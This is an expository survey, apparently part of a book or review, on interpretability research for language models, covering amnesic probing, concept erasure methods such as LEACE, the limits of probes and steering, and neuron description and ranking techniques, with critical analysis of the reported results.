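| Property | Most common label (%) | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
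|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Elazar and colleagues conclude that a high probe score doesn't mean the model uses the information. They report a rank correlation of only about 0.09 (p = 0.87) between probe accuracy and the damage done by removing a property. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because raw accuracies aren't comparable across properties. For named entities, always guessing "no entity" already scores 86.1%. If the properties are ranked by how far the probe beats always guessing the most common label, the correlation with damage rises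 to 0.77. That figure is also unreliable, since there are only six properties, and those with more labels had more directions removed.

Phrase boundaries are a better example of information that a probe finds but the model doesn't seem to use. A probe finds the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, 26 points above guessing, yet deleting this information from the last layer did not hurt the model's performance. But the dependency result shows little, because the deletion removed 738 of the vector's 768 dimensions. Removing random dimensions did nearly as much damage, and giving back the labels restored accuracy only to 73.8%.

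The researchers repeated the experiment with the word hidden, as in BERT's training. Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags then cut accuracy on determiners from 82% to 17% and on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences the model's prediction changed from "and" to "rotate" or from "a" to "final". Part of speech apparently matters most for choosing small grammatical words.

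The layers where a property is easiest to decode can also differ from the layers where it matters. When the word was hidden, removing part of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could extract it accurately only towards the last layers. Removing phrase boundaries did no harm at the last layer but some harm in layers 5 to 7. When the word was visible, removing part of speech from any of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 points, so the later layers could rebuild most of it.

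### What else the removal takes

A probe uses whatever helps it predict its labels, including features that merely correlate with the property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can do this even when the property's own features would give 100% accuracy. Their proof covers linear probes that maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. If a correlated feature helps separate those nearest examples, using it widens the margin, so the trained probe gives it some weight.

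Suppose the first coordinate of a vector encodes a person's profession and the second their gender, and a classifier for profession uses only the sign of the first. A gender probe should have the weights (0, 1), but it learns (0.6, 0.8) because gender and profession correlate in its training data. Projecting out the probe's direction turns the vectors of two people with the same profession, (1, 3) and (1, −3), into (−0.8, 0.6) and (2.08, −1.56), and the classifier now assigns them different professions. Its output therefore depends on gender, which it ignored before the projection. Its accuracy also falls. Under amnesic probing, this drop would count as evidence that the classifier had used gender before the projection.

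In experiments on sentence pairs, sentiment, tweets and artificial data, Kumar and colleagues found that null-space projection removed more of the useful features as the correlation between the removed concept and the task label grew, until the classifier performed at chance.

Another problem is the number of directions INLP removes. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran three of the BERT experiments in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, and this time INLP needed 765 projections to remove the 45 part-of-speech tags. This lowered word accuracy to 14.6%, but removing 765 random directions lowered it to 4.9%. The random-direction control therefore failed for part-of-speech tags, which had passed it comfortably in the original experiment, and it also failed for dependency labels.

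Newer methods calculate what to remove without training a series of probes. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) introduced mean projection, which removes the direction between the average vectors of two classes. One such projection was about as effective as 35 rounds of INLP at preventing linear classifiers from detecting gender in word vectors, and it disturbed the remaining space less.

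*LEACE* (2023) supplied the theory. It contains a proof that no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average vector. (The loss here can be any of the usual convex ones.) The method, whose name stands for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the vectors, measured by mean squared distance:

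r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors, and W now stands for a "whitening" matrix instead of a probe. It rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions. P keeps only the directions in which the whitened vectors vary together with the label, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula then subtracts the result from x. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that this removes at most one direction for a property with two values.

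On BERT, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues needed only 45 directions to remove the 45 tags with LEACE. This lowered word accuracy from 94.1% to 71.0%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 94.0%. Mean projection lowered it to 65.4%. For dependency labels, LEACE lowered accuracy only to 86.8%, compared with 7.1% in the original experiment. Giving back the labels raised accuracy to about 97% in every case. So the last layer of BERT does depend on something tied to part of speech, but most of the accuracy loss in the 2020 experiment probably came from the method.

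But equalising the averages doesn't solve the problem of correlated features. If nurses in the data are mostly women, the average vectors of women and men also differ in profession, and an eraser that equalises them has to remove some of that difference. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a newer eraser, SPLINCE, preserves the relationship between the vectors and a task label, but the researcher has to choose that label in advance.

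### Reading and steering in 2026

Later work on larger models has examined whether the parts of a vector that a probe weights most are also the parts that change the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. The probe's direction w separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

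The researchers broke down the probe's direction, w, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few learned features, here chosen from 16,384. Each feature has its own direction d. They ranked the features by the size of w·d, which measures alignment with the probe, and separately by how strongly a small change in the feature shifts the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common, which is more than the 0.6 expected by chance but still a small overlap. The rank correlation over all features was 0.10.

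They then ablated sets of 16 features and counted how many answers changed:

| Features ablated | Answers changed (%) | Relative shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity of the output | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| Largest contribution to the probe's output | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.00 |

Ablating features that align with the probe changed the probe's output more than the model's. But the result in the fourth row complicates the claim in the paper's title. Tiwari and colleagues chose the features in that row by both alignment and activation, since a feature that rarely fires contributes little however well it aligns. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, and ablating these features changed nearly as many. In this case the probe had found something the model uses,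 but its weights alone were a poor guide to which features carried it. The experiment covers one model and essentially one layer.

Two equally accurate classifiers can also point in different directions, so accuracy doesn't determine which direction a researcher should intervene on. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, sorted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's wrong answers to medical exam questions into three kinds: missing knowledge, broken reasoning, and "overthinking", where the model usually gets the question right but fails in a long chain of reasoning. A trained probe identified the kind of failure with 51.2% accuracy, and vectors computed from differences between averages did so with 51.5%, where chance is 33.3%. Yet the two sets of vectors were roughly 57 to 77 degrees apart (cosine 0.23 to 0.54).

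Liu tried to correct the failures by adding such vectors to the residual stream while the model answered 1,273 questions. None of the 29 configurations reliably helped. Projecting out the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, whereas ten random projections raised it by 0.3 on average, so the direction seems to overlap with something the model needs. But the signal was weak. The overthinking probe scored 71.6%, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the majority class, and a whitened version of the projection lowered accuracy by only 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

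The opposite mismatch also occurs. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied function vectors, which are a model's average activations on prompts with worked examples of a task minus its average activations on prompts without them. Adding such a vector can steer the model to perform the task. Nadaf compared this steering with the logit lens, which applies the model's own word-scoring step to its intermediate layers to see whether the right answer is already among the top ten. The study covered six models and twelve tasks, such as naming capitals or forming plurals. In ten of the 72 model-task pairs, steering worked but the lens found the answer in fewer than one example in ten. On capitals in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, steering reached 88% accuracy and the lens never exceeded 5.6%.

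The logit lens is a limited decoder, so Nadaf also trained probes with a hidden layer and checked them against control tasks. The probes recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. For the colours of objects, their top-ten accuracy was 82% to 88% across the models, but probes trained on shuffled labels did at least as well. There are few colours, so a probe can score highly by listing the common ones.

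The remaining five cases have a plausible explanation. The decoders were used to find the answer in runs without steering, while the steering vector seems to encode an instruction to perform the task, which later layers then carry out. Steering worked best in early layers, and answers usually became readable only in late ones. So even if "Paris" can't be decoded from a layer, an intervention there may still lead the model to say "Paris".

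### What a probe plus an intervention can claim

Selectively removing a property from a model's representations, with random directions and restored labels as controls, can show that the model's predictions depend on that property or on something closely correlated with it. The LEACE experiment shows this for part of speech in BERT. Telling the property apart from its correlate requires data in which the two vary independently, because an eraser is fitted only to correlations.

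Ravichander and colleagues argue that when a researcher suppresses a property, unchanged accuracy is more informative than a drop. Unchanged accuracy shows that the model doesn't need the property for the task, while a drop could have other causes. The layer experiments on BERT limit this conclusion. Unchanged accuracy after removal at the last layer shows only that the model no longer needs the information there, and linear removal at an earlier layer may leave enough for later layers to rebuild it.

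Changing a property is a more specific test than deleting it, because a change predicts a particular error. If a model uses the subject's number, switching it from singular to plural should turn "is" into "are", while general damage would make both forms less reliable. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) applied this approach to subject-verb agreement by modifying what the vectors encode about relative clauses. The researcher still has to check that the vectors take the modified values in ordinary runs, as the misleading plural feature in Pythia-70m showed.

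Projections also act on directions that span many coordinates of a vector, so a successful intervention of this kind does not show whether a few neurons or hundreds carry the property.

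## Describing a neuron by the inputs that activate it

A probe needs a property chosen beforehand and examples labelled for it. In *TX-Ray*, Rethmeier, Saxena and Augenstein (2019) object to both requirements. Labels are expensive, and a probe that works on one kind of text may be unreliable on another. A probe also can't find what its designer didn't foresee, such as groups of words that a network has formed but no linguist has named. Rethmeier et al. instead start from a neuron and list the words that activate it most. This needs no labels, but someone still has to interpret the list, without known answers to check the interpretation against.

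### A list of words for every neuron

The idea comes from research on images. Erhan and colleagues suggested in 2009 that the inputs to which a unit responds most strongly give a good first approximation of what it does. Merging many images into one readable summary is hard, but a program can easily tally words. In TX-Ray a neuron is a hidden unit of a recurrent network, and the method builds its list in three steps:

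1. Run the network over a text. For each token, find the neuron with the highest activation, and record the token, the neuron and the activation.
2. For each neuron, average the recorded activations of each distinct token.
3. Divide these averages by their sum, so that they add up to 1.

The result is the neuron's preference distribution. A neuron that never has the highest activation gets an empty one. Here is an invented network with three neurons, reading four tokens:

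| Token | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.90 | neuron 1, 0.30 |
| film | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.17 | neuron 1, 0.18 |
| no | 0.34 | 0.31 | −0.88 | neuron 1, 0.34 |
| great | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.61 | neuron 3, 0.61 |

Neuron 1's average activation is 0.32 on "no" and 0.18 on "film". Dividing each by their sum, 0.50, gives a distribution of 0.64 for "no" and 0.36 for "film".

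To measure how much a neuron has changed, Rethmeier and colleagues take its distributions p and q at two points in training, or on two different texts, and compute the Hellinger distance between them:

H(p, q) = (1/√2) · √( Σ (√pₖ − √qₖ)² )

The sum runs over every token k in either distribution. Suppose that after more training neuron 1 has a distribution of 0.64 for "no" and 0.36 for "dull". The square roots differ by 0.6 for "film", 0 for "no" and 0.6 for "dull", so H = √0.72 / √2 = 0.6. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no token in common. The formula doesn't account for meaning, so the distance would also be 0.6 if the new token were "movie" instead of "dull".

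The invented network also shows what the method misses. Neuron 2 responds to "no" almost as strongly as neuron 1, yet its distribution is empty. Neuron 3 separates "no" from the other words better than either, but its activation for "no" is large and negative, so its distribution contains only "great". In a real network with 1,500 neurons, step 1 keeps only one of the 1,500 activations for each token. Step 2 then discards frequency, so a word for which a neuron had the highest activation once counts as much as a word for which it did so a thousand times at the same strength.

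### Neurons during pretraining

Rethmeier and colleagues trained a recurrent network with one layer of 1,500 units to predict the next word in WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They trained it for 50 epochs, or passes through the text. After epochs 1, 48 and 49, they used the network to build preference distributions from the first 400,000 tokens.

They call a neuron "shared" if its distribution is non-empty at both of the epochs they compare. Epochs 1 and 48 had 544 shared neurons, and epochs 48 and 49 had 1,335. They conclude that pretraining spreads the highest activations over more and more neurons, and their counts support this. At least 1,335 of the 1,500 neurons had a non-empty distribution at epoch 48, which leaves at most 165 without one, so no more than 709 (544 + 165) can have had one at epoch 1. The distributions of shared neurons also shrank, from an average of 945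 distinct tokens at epoch 1 to 525 at epoch 48. Some shrinking was to be expected because about twice as many neurons were dividing up the same 400,000 tokens, so the drop is weaker evidence of specialisation than it first appears.

The claim that neurons stabilize late in training has weaker support. Hellinger distances were 99.92% smaller on average between epochs 48 and 49 than between epochs 1 and 48. But the first pair is 47 epochs apart and the second only one, so even a network that changed at a constant rate might show a large drop. Comparing epochs 1 and 2 with epochs 48 and 49 would have kept both gaps at one epoch. The training loss had levelled off by the end, so the neurons probably did change less, but it is unclear by how much.

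They also report that the network learned parts of speech within the first epoch. They tagged the text automatically, added up the recorded activation for each part of speech, and compared each one's share of the total activation with its share of the words. The two sets of shares were already similar after epoch 1 and nearly identical after epoch 49.

This comparison relies on a tagger trained on labelled text and on a property chosen in advance, parts of speech, both of which the method was supposed to avoid. Much of the match could also reflect how common each part of speech is. The method records only each token's highest activation, so if a quarter of the tokens are nouns, and these activations are about as large on nouns as on other words, nouns get about a quarter of the total whatever the network has learned. An untrained network might well pass the same test, but the researchers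 didn't include one. The comparison also adds up activations across all the neurons, so the result would be the same if every neuron responded to a random mixture of nouns, verbs and prepositions.

The word lists for individual neurons are better evidence of what changed. Neuron 38 preferred the word "with" at all three epochs. Neuron 296 preferred "condition" at epoch 1, but its list was quite different by epoch 48.

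### What fine-tuning changed

The researchers next ran the trained network, without changing it, on film reviews from the website IMDB. They found that 1,323 of the 1,500 neurons had non-empty lists on both Wikipedia and the reviews, and took this as a sign of broad transfer. This criterion is easy to meet, because a neuron only has to be the most active one on a single token in each text, and the two tokens may be unrelated. Neuron 637, for example, preferred unrelated words in the two texts. Neuron 1360 is a more convincing case of transfer, since it preferred "no" in both texts and also "but" in the reviews.

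They then added a small classifier and fine-tuned the network to label reviews as positive or negative, stopping at an F1 score of about 80% on the test reviews. (F1 is similar to accuracy but combines two kinds of error, described below.) On the same reviews, 675 neurons had a list both before and after fine-tuning, 85 gained one, and the remaining 740 had none afterwards. Some of the new lists look relevant to the task. For example, neuron 200's list of 141 words includes "great" and "superb". Others are based on very little data. Neuron 688's list contains only the word "archer", and Rethmeier and colleagues suggest that it may detect an animated series of that name. Its recorded activations add up to 0.48, which could come from a single token.

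To check whether the lists say anything about what matters for the task, they removed four groups of neurons from the fine-tuned network:

| Neurons removed | Share of recorded activation (%) | Change in training F1 (%) | Change in test F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 740 with no list | 0 | +3.65 | +2.80 |
| 20 with the least recorded activation | 0.004 | −3.79 | 0.00 |
| 20 with the most recorded activation | 83.1 | −4.99 | −1.43 |
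| 85 that gained a list | 3.0 | −3.71 | −3.87 |

The changes are relative, so a gain of 2.80% on a score of 80 is about 2.2 points. Removing the 85 new neurons lowered the score on test reviews the most. Rethmeier and colleagues reason that these neurons hold knowledge from the labels that no other neurons hold, whereas several neurons may hold the same knowledge from pretraining. That may be right, but they didn't remove 85 random neurons for comparison, and the neighbouring rows cover only 20 neurons each.

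Other rows are evidence against the method's way of measuring importance. The 20 neurons with 83% of the recorded activation mattered less on test reviews than the 85 with 3%. Removing the 740 neurons without a list also changed the results, so their activations had been reaching the classifier, and apparently making it worse. The record leaves them out because it includes only each token's most active neuron.

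The improvement from pruning neurons did not carry over to translation. *Understanding and Analyzing Model Robustness and Knowledge-Transfer in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Saxena, 2020) applied TX-Ray to networks that learned to translate English into German, French and Spanish from 40,000 sentence pairs. Pruning neurons lowered translation quality, did not help the networks generalise, and made them forget more of what they had learned earlier.

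### The interpretability illusion

A more common way to interpret a neuron is to run the model over a large collection of texts, sort them by the neuron's activation, and look for a theme in the top ten or twenty, called its top-activating examples. Unlike TX-Ray, this approach covers every neuron, including those that are never the most active. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that a neuron's theme can change with the collection of texts used.

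One study of BERT treated as neurons the 768 coordinates of the model's last-layer vector at a special first position, which researchers often use as a summary of the whole sentence. In a set of 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In a set of Wikipedia passages, the most activating sentences began with a date and reported an event, like a fighter pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In a sample from novels, they described characters taking a document from a briefcase or a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Each collection, viewed alone, seems to show clearly what the neuron does, but each suggests a different role.

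The researchers then added a second collection from Wikipedia and checked how common this is. Pairs of annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were top-activating examples or random ones. Some sets were the top examples for a random direction, found by ranking sentences by a random weighted sum of all 768 coordinates.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern (%) | Annotators disagreed (%) |
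|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples of a neuron | 25 | 80 | 8 |
| Top examples of a random direction | 33 | 82 | 18 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14 | 38 |

The top examples for random directions looked as meaningful as those for neurons, so a clear theme in a neuron's top examples is no evidence that the neuron is a special unit. Each neuron also showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four collections.

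Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's vectors. Each collection occupies its own region of the space, and a linear classifier could tell the collections apart with high accuracy. Within a region, sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to lie near each other and share a theme, whether or not the direction represents that theme. A few unusual sentences also recur. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most outlying 1% of Quora questions filled 48% of all the top places. But the illusion persisted when the researchers left these out. Some annotators also saw patterns much more readily than others.

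The neurons did carry some information that held across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. It did for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in each collection, compared with 1.7% by chance. The pattern appeared in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, which is far more than chance would produce. Finding these patterns requires looking at a neuron's whole range of activations, because the top ten sentences don't reveal them.

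The annotated neurons are all output coordinates of the last layer. The hidden units of an MLP block are arguably more natural units and may behave less like random directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) addresses a related problem with a bootstrap procedure, which repeats the analysis on resampled data and returns a set of candidate concepts with a guaranteed probability of including the right one. Resampling the Quora questions would not add text from other datasets, so the procedure on its own would not have exposed the problem with neuron 221.

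### Descriptions written by language models

Nobody can read the top examples of several hundred thousand neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 do it for GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 MLP neurons. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out the procedure:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most.
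2. Show GPT-4 the tokens with their activations and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give another copy of GPT-4 only the description, and have it predict the neuron's activation on each token of some texts.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

A perfect description would score 1. More than 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. But the vast majority scored poorly, according to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147, and scores were lower in later layers and in larger models.

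Bills and colleagues also devised a stricter test, ablation scoring, which replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones while the model runs. With D for the average difference between the model's original output probabilities and those after a replacement, the score is

1 − D(predicted activations) / D(average activation)

If the predicted activations shift the output by 0.02 and the neuron's average activation shifts it by 0.08, the score is 0.75. A description that does no better than the average scores 0. This test takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they had found to be a reasonable substitute.

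Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at Transluce, a research organisation, extended the approach to a newer model in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. They described all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at about $0.046 each, or roughly $21,000 in total. They generated 25 candidate descriptions per neuron and kept the one with the highest score. Scores for the same neuron can differ a lot. For one neuron in the last layer, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. On a sample of neurons that the researchers also described by hand, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. This comparison favoured the automatic descriptions, because the researchers had selected them using the same kind of score.

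Choi and colleagues described each neuron's most positive and most negative activations separately, because Llama's MLP blocks can produce both. One neuron activated most positively on mentions of "east" and most negatively on places in the Pacific Northwest. They concede that behaviour sometimes depends on activations less extreme than those in the top examples, which their descriptions may not cover.

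### Testing the descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) sampled 300 neurons from those whose GPT-4 descriptions scored best, at 0.8 or higher. They tested each description on two sets of sentences, one to measure precision (whether the neuron fired on words that fit the description) and one to measure recall (whether the description covered words on which the neuron had fired). On average, precision was 0.64, recall was 0.50 and F1, their harmonic mean, was 0.56. Descriptions paired with neurons at random had an F1 of zero, so the GPT-4 descriptions do contain information. But a neuron that GPT-4 had labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one test sentence and not on "Thursday" in another.

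Among these neurons, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the texts used for scoring, five of which were top-activating examples and five random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its description reads "the years 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about "2001", but the score will reflect the error only if "2001" occurs in one of the random texts. If one text in a thousand contains it, the chance of this is about 0.5%.

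The research group EleutherAI gives a similar example of a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad but can score well. A description that mentions "don't" but not "won't" is too narrow.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, used these two kinds of error to test the scores. They start with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that activates on the dogs and the cat. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either.

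| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a neuron activates on any mention of a pet, the description "animal" has the same recall as "pet", because both fit every input that activates the neuron. The descriptions "dog" and "cat" have the same precision as "pet", because every input they fit activates the neuron. People who judge a description by whether it fits a neuron's top examples are measuring only recall, so they accept descriptions that are too general.

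Oikarinen and colleagues took neurons from vision and language models with the correct labels for each, and either deleted half of the labels at random or doubled the number of labels by adding wrong ones. A sound score should drop in both cases, but only five of the 18 scores they tested reliably did: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve. Correlation on random samples dropped for more than 99% of neurons in both tests, but correlation on a mixture of top and random examples dropped for only 60% when the researchers added wrong labels. Choi and colleagues scored their descriptions on 20 top examples and five random ones, hoping that the random ones would penalise broad descriptions, but this result suggests that the penalty is weak.

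Most neurons fire rarely, so a small random sample of inputs may contain no strong activations. Having people judge a wider range of inputs is also expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports cutting the cost of one such study, on vision neurons, from an estimated $108,000 to $720.

### Neurons with several meanings

Some low scores are due more to the neurons than to the method. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated kinds of input, so no short description can fit it well. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

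*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) introduces a method that gives each neuron five descriptions. The method collects 1,000 texts from the top 1% of the neuron's activations, sorts them into five clusters by meaning, and has a language model describe each cluster. Earlier work at OpenAI had marked neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly responding to a single concept, but its PRISM descriptions included numbers and time periods, personal experiences, and the articles "a" and "an".

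PRISM always produces five clusters, so the number is not a finding. The informative results are how much the descriptions differ and how well they fit. To test the fit, the researchers generated new texts for each description and measured, in AUROC, how well the neuron's activation separated them from ordinary text. The best of the five descriptions averaged 0.85. When the researchers shuffled the descriptions among neurons, the best of five still averaged 0.65, since the best of five guesses usually beats chance. Averaged over all five, real descriptions scored 0.65 and shuffled ones 0.52, so the typical description is only modestly informative. Oikarinen and colleagues also found that scores of this kind, which compare activations on texts that fit a description with activations on other texts, often stay the same when a description covers only half of what activates a neuron.

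Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, let the number of meanings vary. One language model writes a long description from the top examples, another breaks it into single conditions, and a clustering step merges similar conditions. The system then rewrites each description several times, using its score as feedback. In the four layers they studied in each model, neurons had these averages:

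| Model | Meanings per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

The number of meanings depends on how finely the language model splits its description and where the clustering sets its boundaries. The gap between Llama and the other two could be real, or it could come from these choices. The top examples here came from chat logs and web text, and given the BERT results, it would be useful to check whether the same meanings emerge from each source separately.

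### Whether a described neuron affects the output

Even an accurate description of the inputs that activate a neuron does not show what the neuron does. For example, OpenAI notes that a neuron that activates on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help count sentences.

Huang and colleagues tested such descriptions with activation patching in GPT-2 XL, which completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, patching in its value from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in this way. They therefore patched groups of neurons whose descriptions mentioned numbers, verbs, time or places, starting with the highest-scoring descriptions. On most tasks these groups had about as much effect as neurons picked at random, and only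 the number neurons did better.

Choosing neurons by their activations, without using descriptions, worked much better. Huang and colleagues ranked neurons by how closely their activation tracked the relevant words, and in the first layer the top 20% accounted for 80% of the causal effect.

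## Ranking neurons by how well they predict a property

Researchers can also use words labelled for a property such as tense, as they would for an ordinary probe, to rank neurons by how well their activations predict that property. In most of these studies, a neuron is one coordinate of a layer's output vector.

Researchers rank neurons with approximate methods because no practical method can guarantee the best list. There are roughly 10⁷⁹ ways to choose 50 neurons from the 768 in a layer of BERT-base, and the best set of 50 may not contain the best set of 10.

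### Three ranking methods

Dalvi and colleagues train a linear probe and rank neurons by its weights θ. They add two penalties to the probe's usual loss:

loss = −Σ log P(right label) + λ₁ Σ |θ| + λ₂ Σ θ²

The first sum runs over the labelled words and the other two over the weights. The sum of absolute weights is the L1 penalty, the sum of squares is the L2 penalty, and their combination is called an elastic net. λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each penalty. For a single label, the neuron with the largest absolute weight ranks first. For a set of labels, such as 45 part-of-speech tags, Dalvi and colleagues start with the few neurons that make up a small percentage of each tag's total weight, then raise the percentage in steps and add new neurons to the list as they appear.

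Another approach is to add neurons one at a time, always choosing the one that helps the probe most. With an ordinary probe this would mean training more than 37,000 probes to pick 50 neurons for one property. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, avoid this with a probe that they train only once. For each value v of the property, such as past or present, they fit a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to the vectors h of the words with that value. Its parameters are a mean μᵥ and a covariance matrix Σᵥ, which records how the neurons vary together. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each value:

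p(v | h) = p(v) N(h; μᵥ, Σᵥ) / (the same product summed over all values)

To get the probe for a smaller set of neurons, they delete the other neurons' entries from μᵥ and Σᵥ. If C is the set chosen so far, the next neuron is the j that maximises

Σ log p(right value | activations of C and j)

over words that the probe did not see in training.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, propose a ranking that needs no probe, which they call Probeless. They average the vectors of all words with value z to get q(z), and score each neuron by the differences between these averages:

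r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|, summed over pairs of values

If a neuron's average activation is 0.9 on past-tense verbs and 0.2 on present-tense verbs, its score is the difference, 0.7. A neuron with the same average on both tenses but a much wider spread on one would score zero, although the Gaussian probe could use the difference in spread.

### Two neurons with the same signal

The choice of penalty affects which neurons a linear probe picks out. Suppose the activation of neuron 2 is always exactly twice that of neuron 1, so the two are perfectly correlated and carry the same information. If a is the activation of neuron 1, a probe with weights w₁ and w₂ computes (w₁ + 2w₂) × a. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 2 therefore makes the same predictions, and only the penalties distinguish them:

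| Weights on neurons 1 and 2 | L1 penalty | L2 penalty | Sum of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 2.0 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 0 and 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.4 and 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| 0.2 and 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.85 | 1.95 |

The L1 penalty is lowest when the probe uses only neuron 2, so neuron 1 gets a weight of zero and seems irrelevant. The L2 penalty is lowest with weights of 0.4 and 0.8, so both neurons appear on the list. An elastic net with equal penalties gives weights between these, 0.2 and 0.9. If the two neurons had identical activations, the L1 penalty would be the same for weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2. Which neuron the probe selected would then depend on arbitrary details of training, such as its starting weights.

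Neuron 2 ranks higher only because its activations are larger. Sajjad and colleagues note that the variance of neurons differs strikingly between layers, and recommend standardising activations before any probing of this kind.

The greedy Gaussian method picks one neuron of the pair and then gains nothing by adding the other, because a copy brings no new information. Probeless scores each neuron separately, so both can rank high. A neuron may therefore be missing from a list only because another neuron on it carries the same signal.

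### How many neurons a property needs

Dalvi and colleagues ranked neurons in recurrent networks for translation and language modelling, and counted how many it took to make up the top 25% of the weight for each label. Nouns, verbs and adjectives each took several dozen. The end of a sentence and question adverbs such as "where" took fewer than ten, and months took only a couple. The words that most activated one neuron in a translation network were nearly all months, but included "presidential".

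Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues applied the same ranking to four larger models in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020). They concatenated the vectors from all layers (9,984 neurons for BERT) and looked for the smallest set of top-ranked neurons that let a retrained probe come within about half a percentage point of the accuracy of a probe trained on all the neurons.

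| Task | BERT | XLNet | Transformer ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 9,984 | 9,984 | 7,168 | 3,072 |
| Parts of speech | 400 | 400 | 430 | 368 |
| Word meaning categories | 400 | 400 | 716 | 307 |
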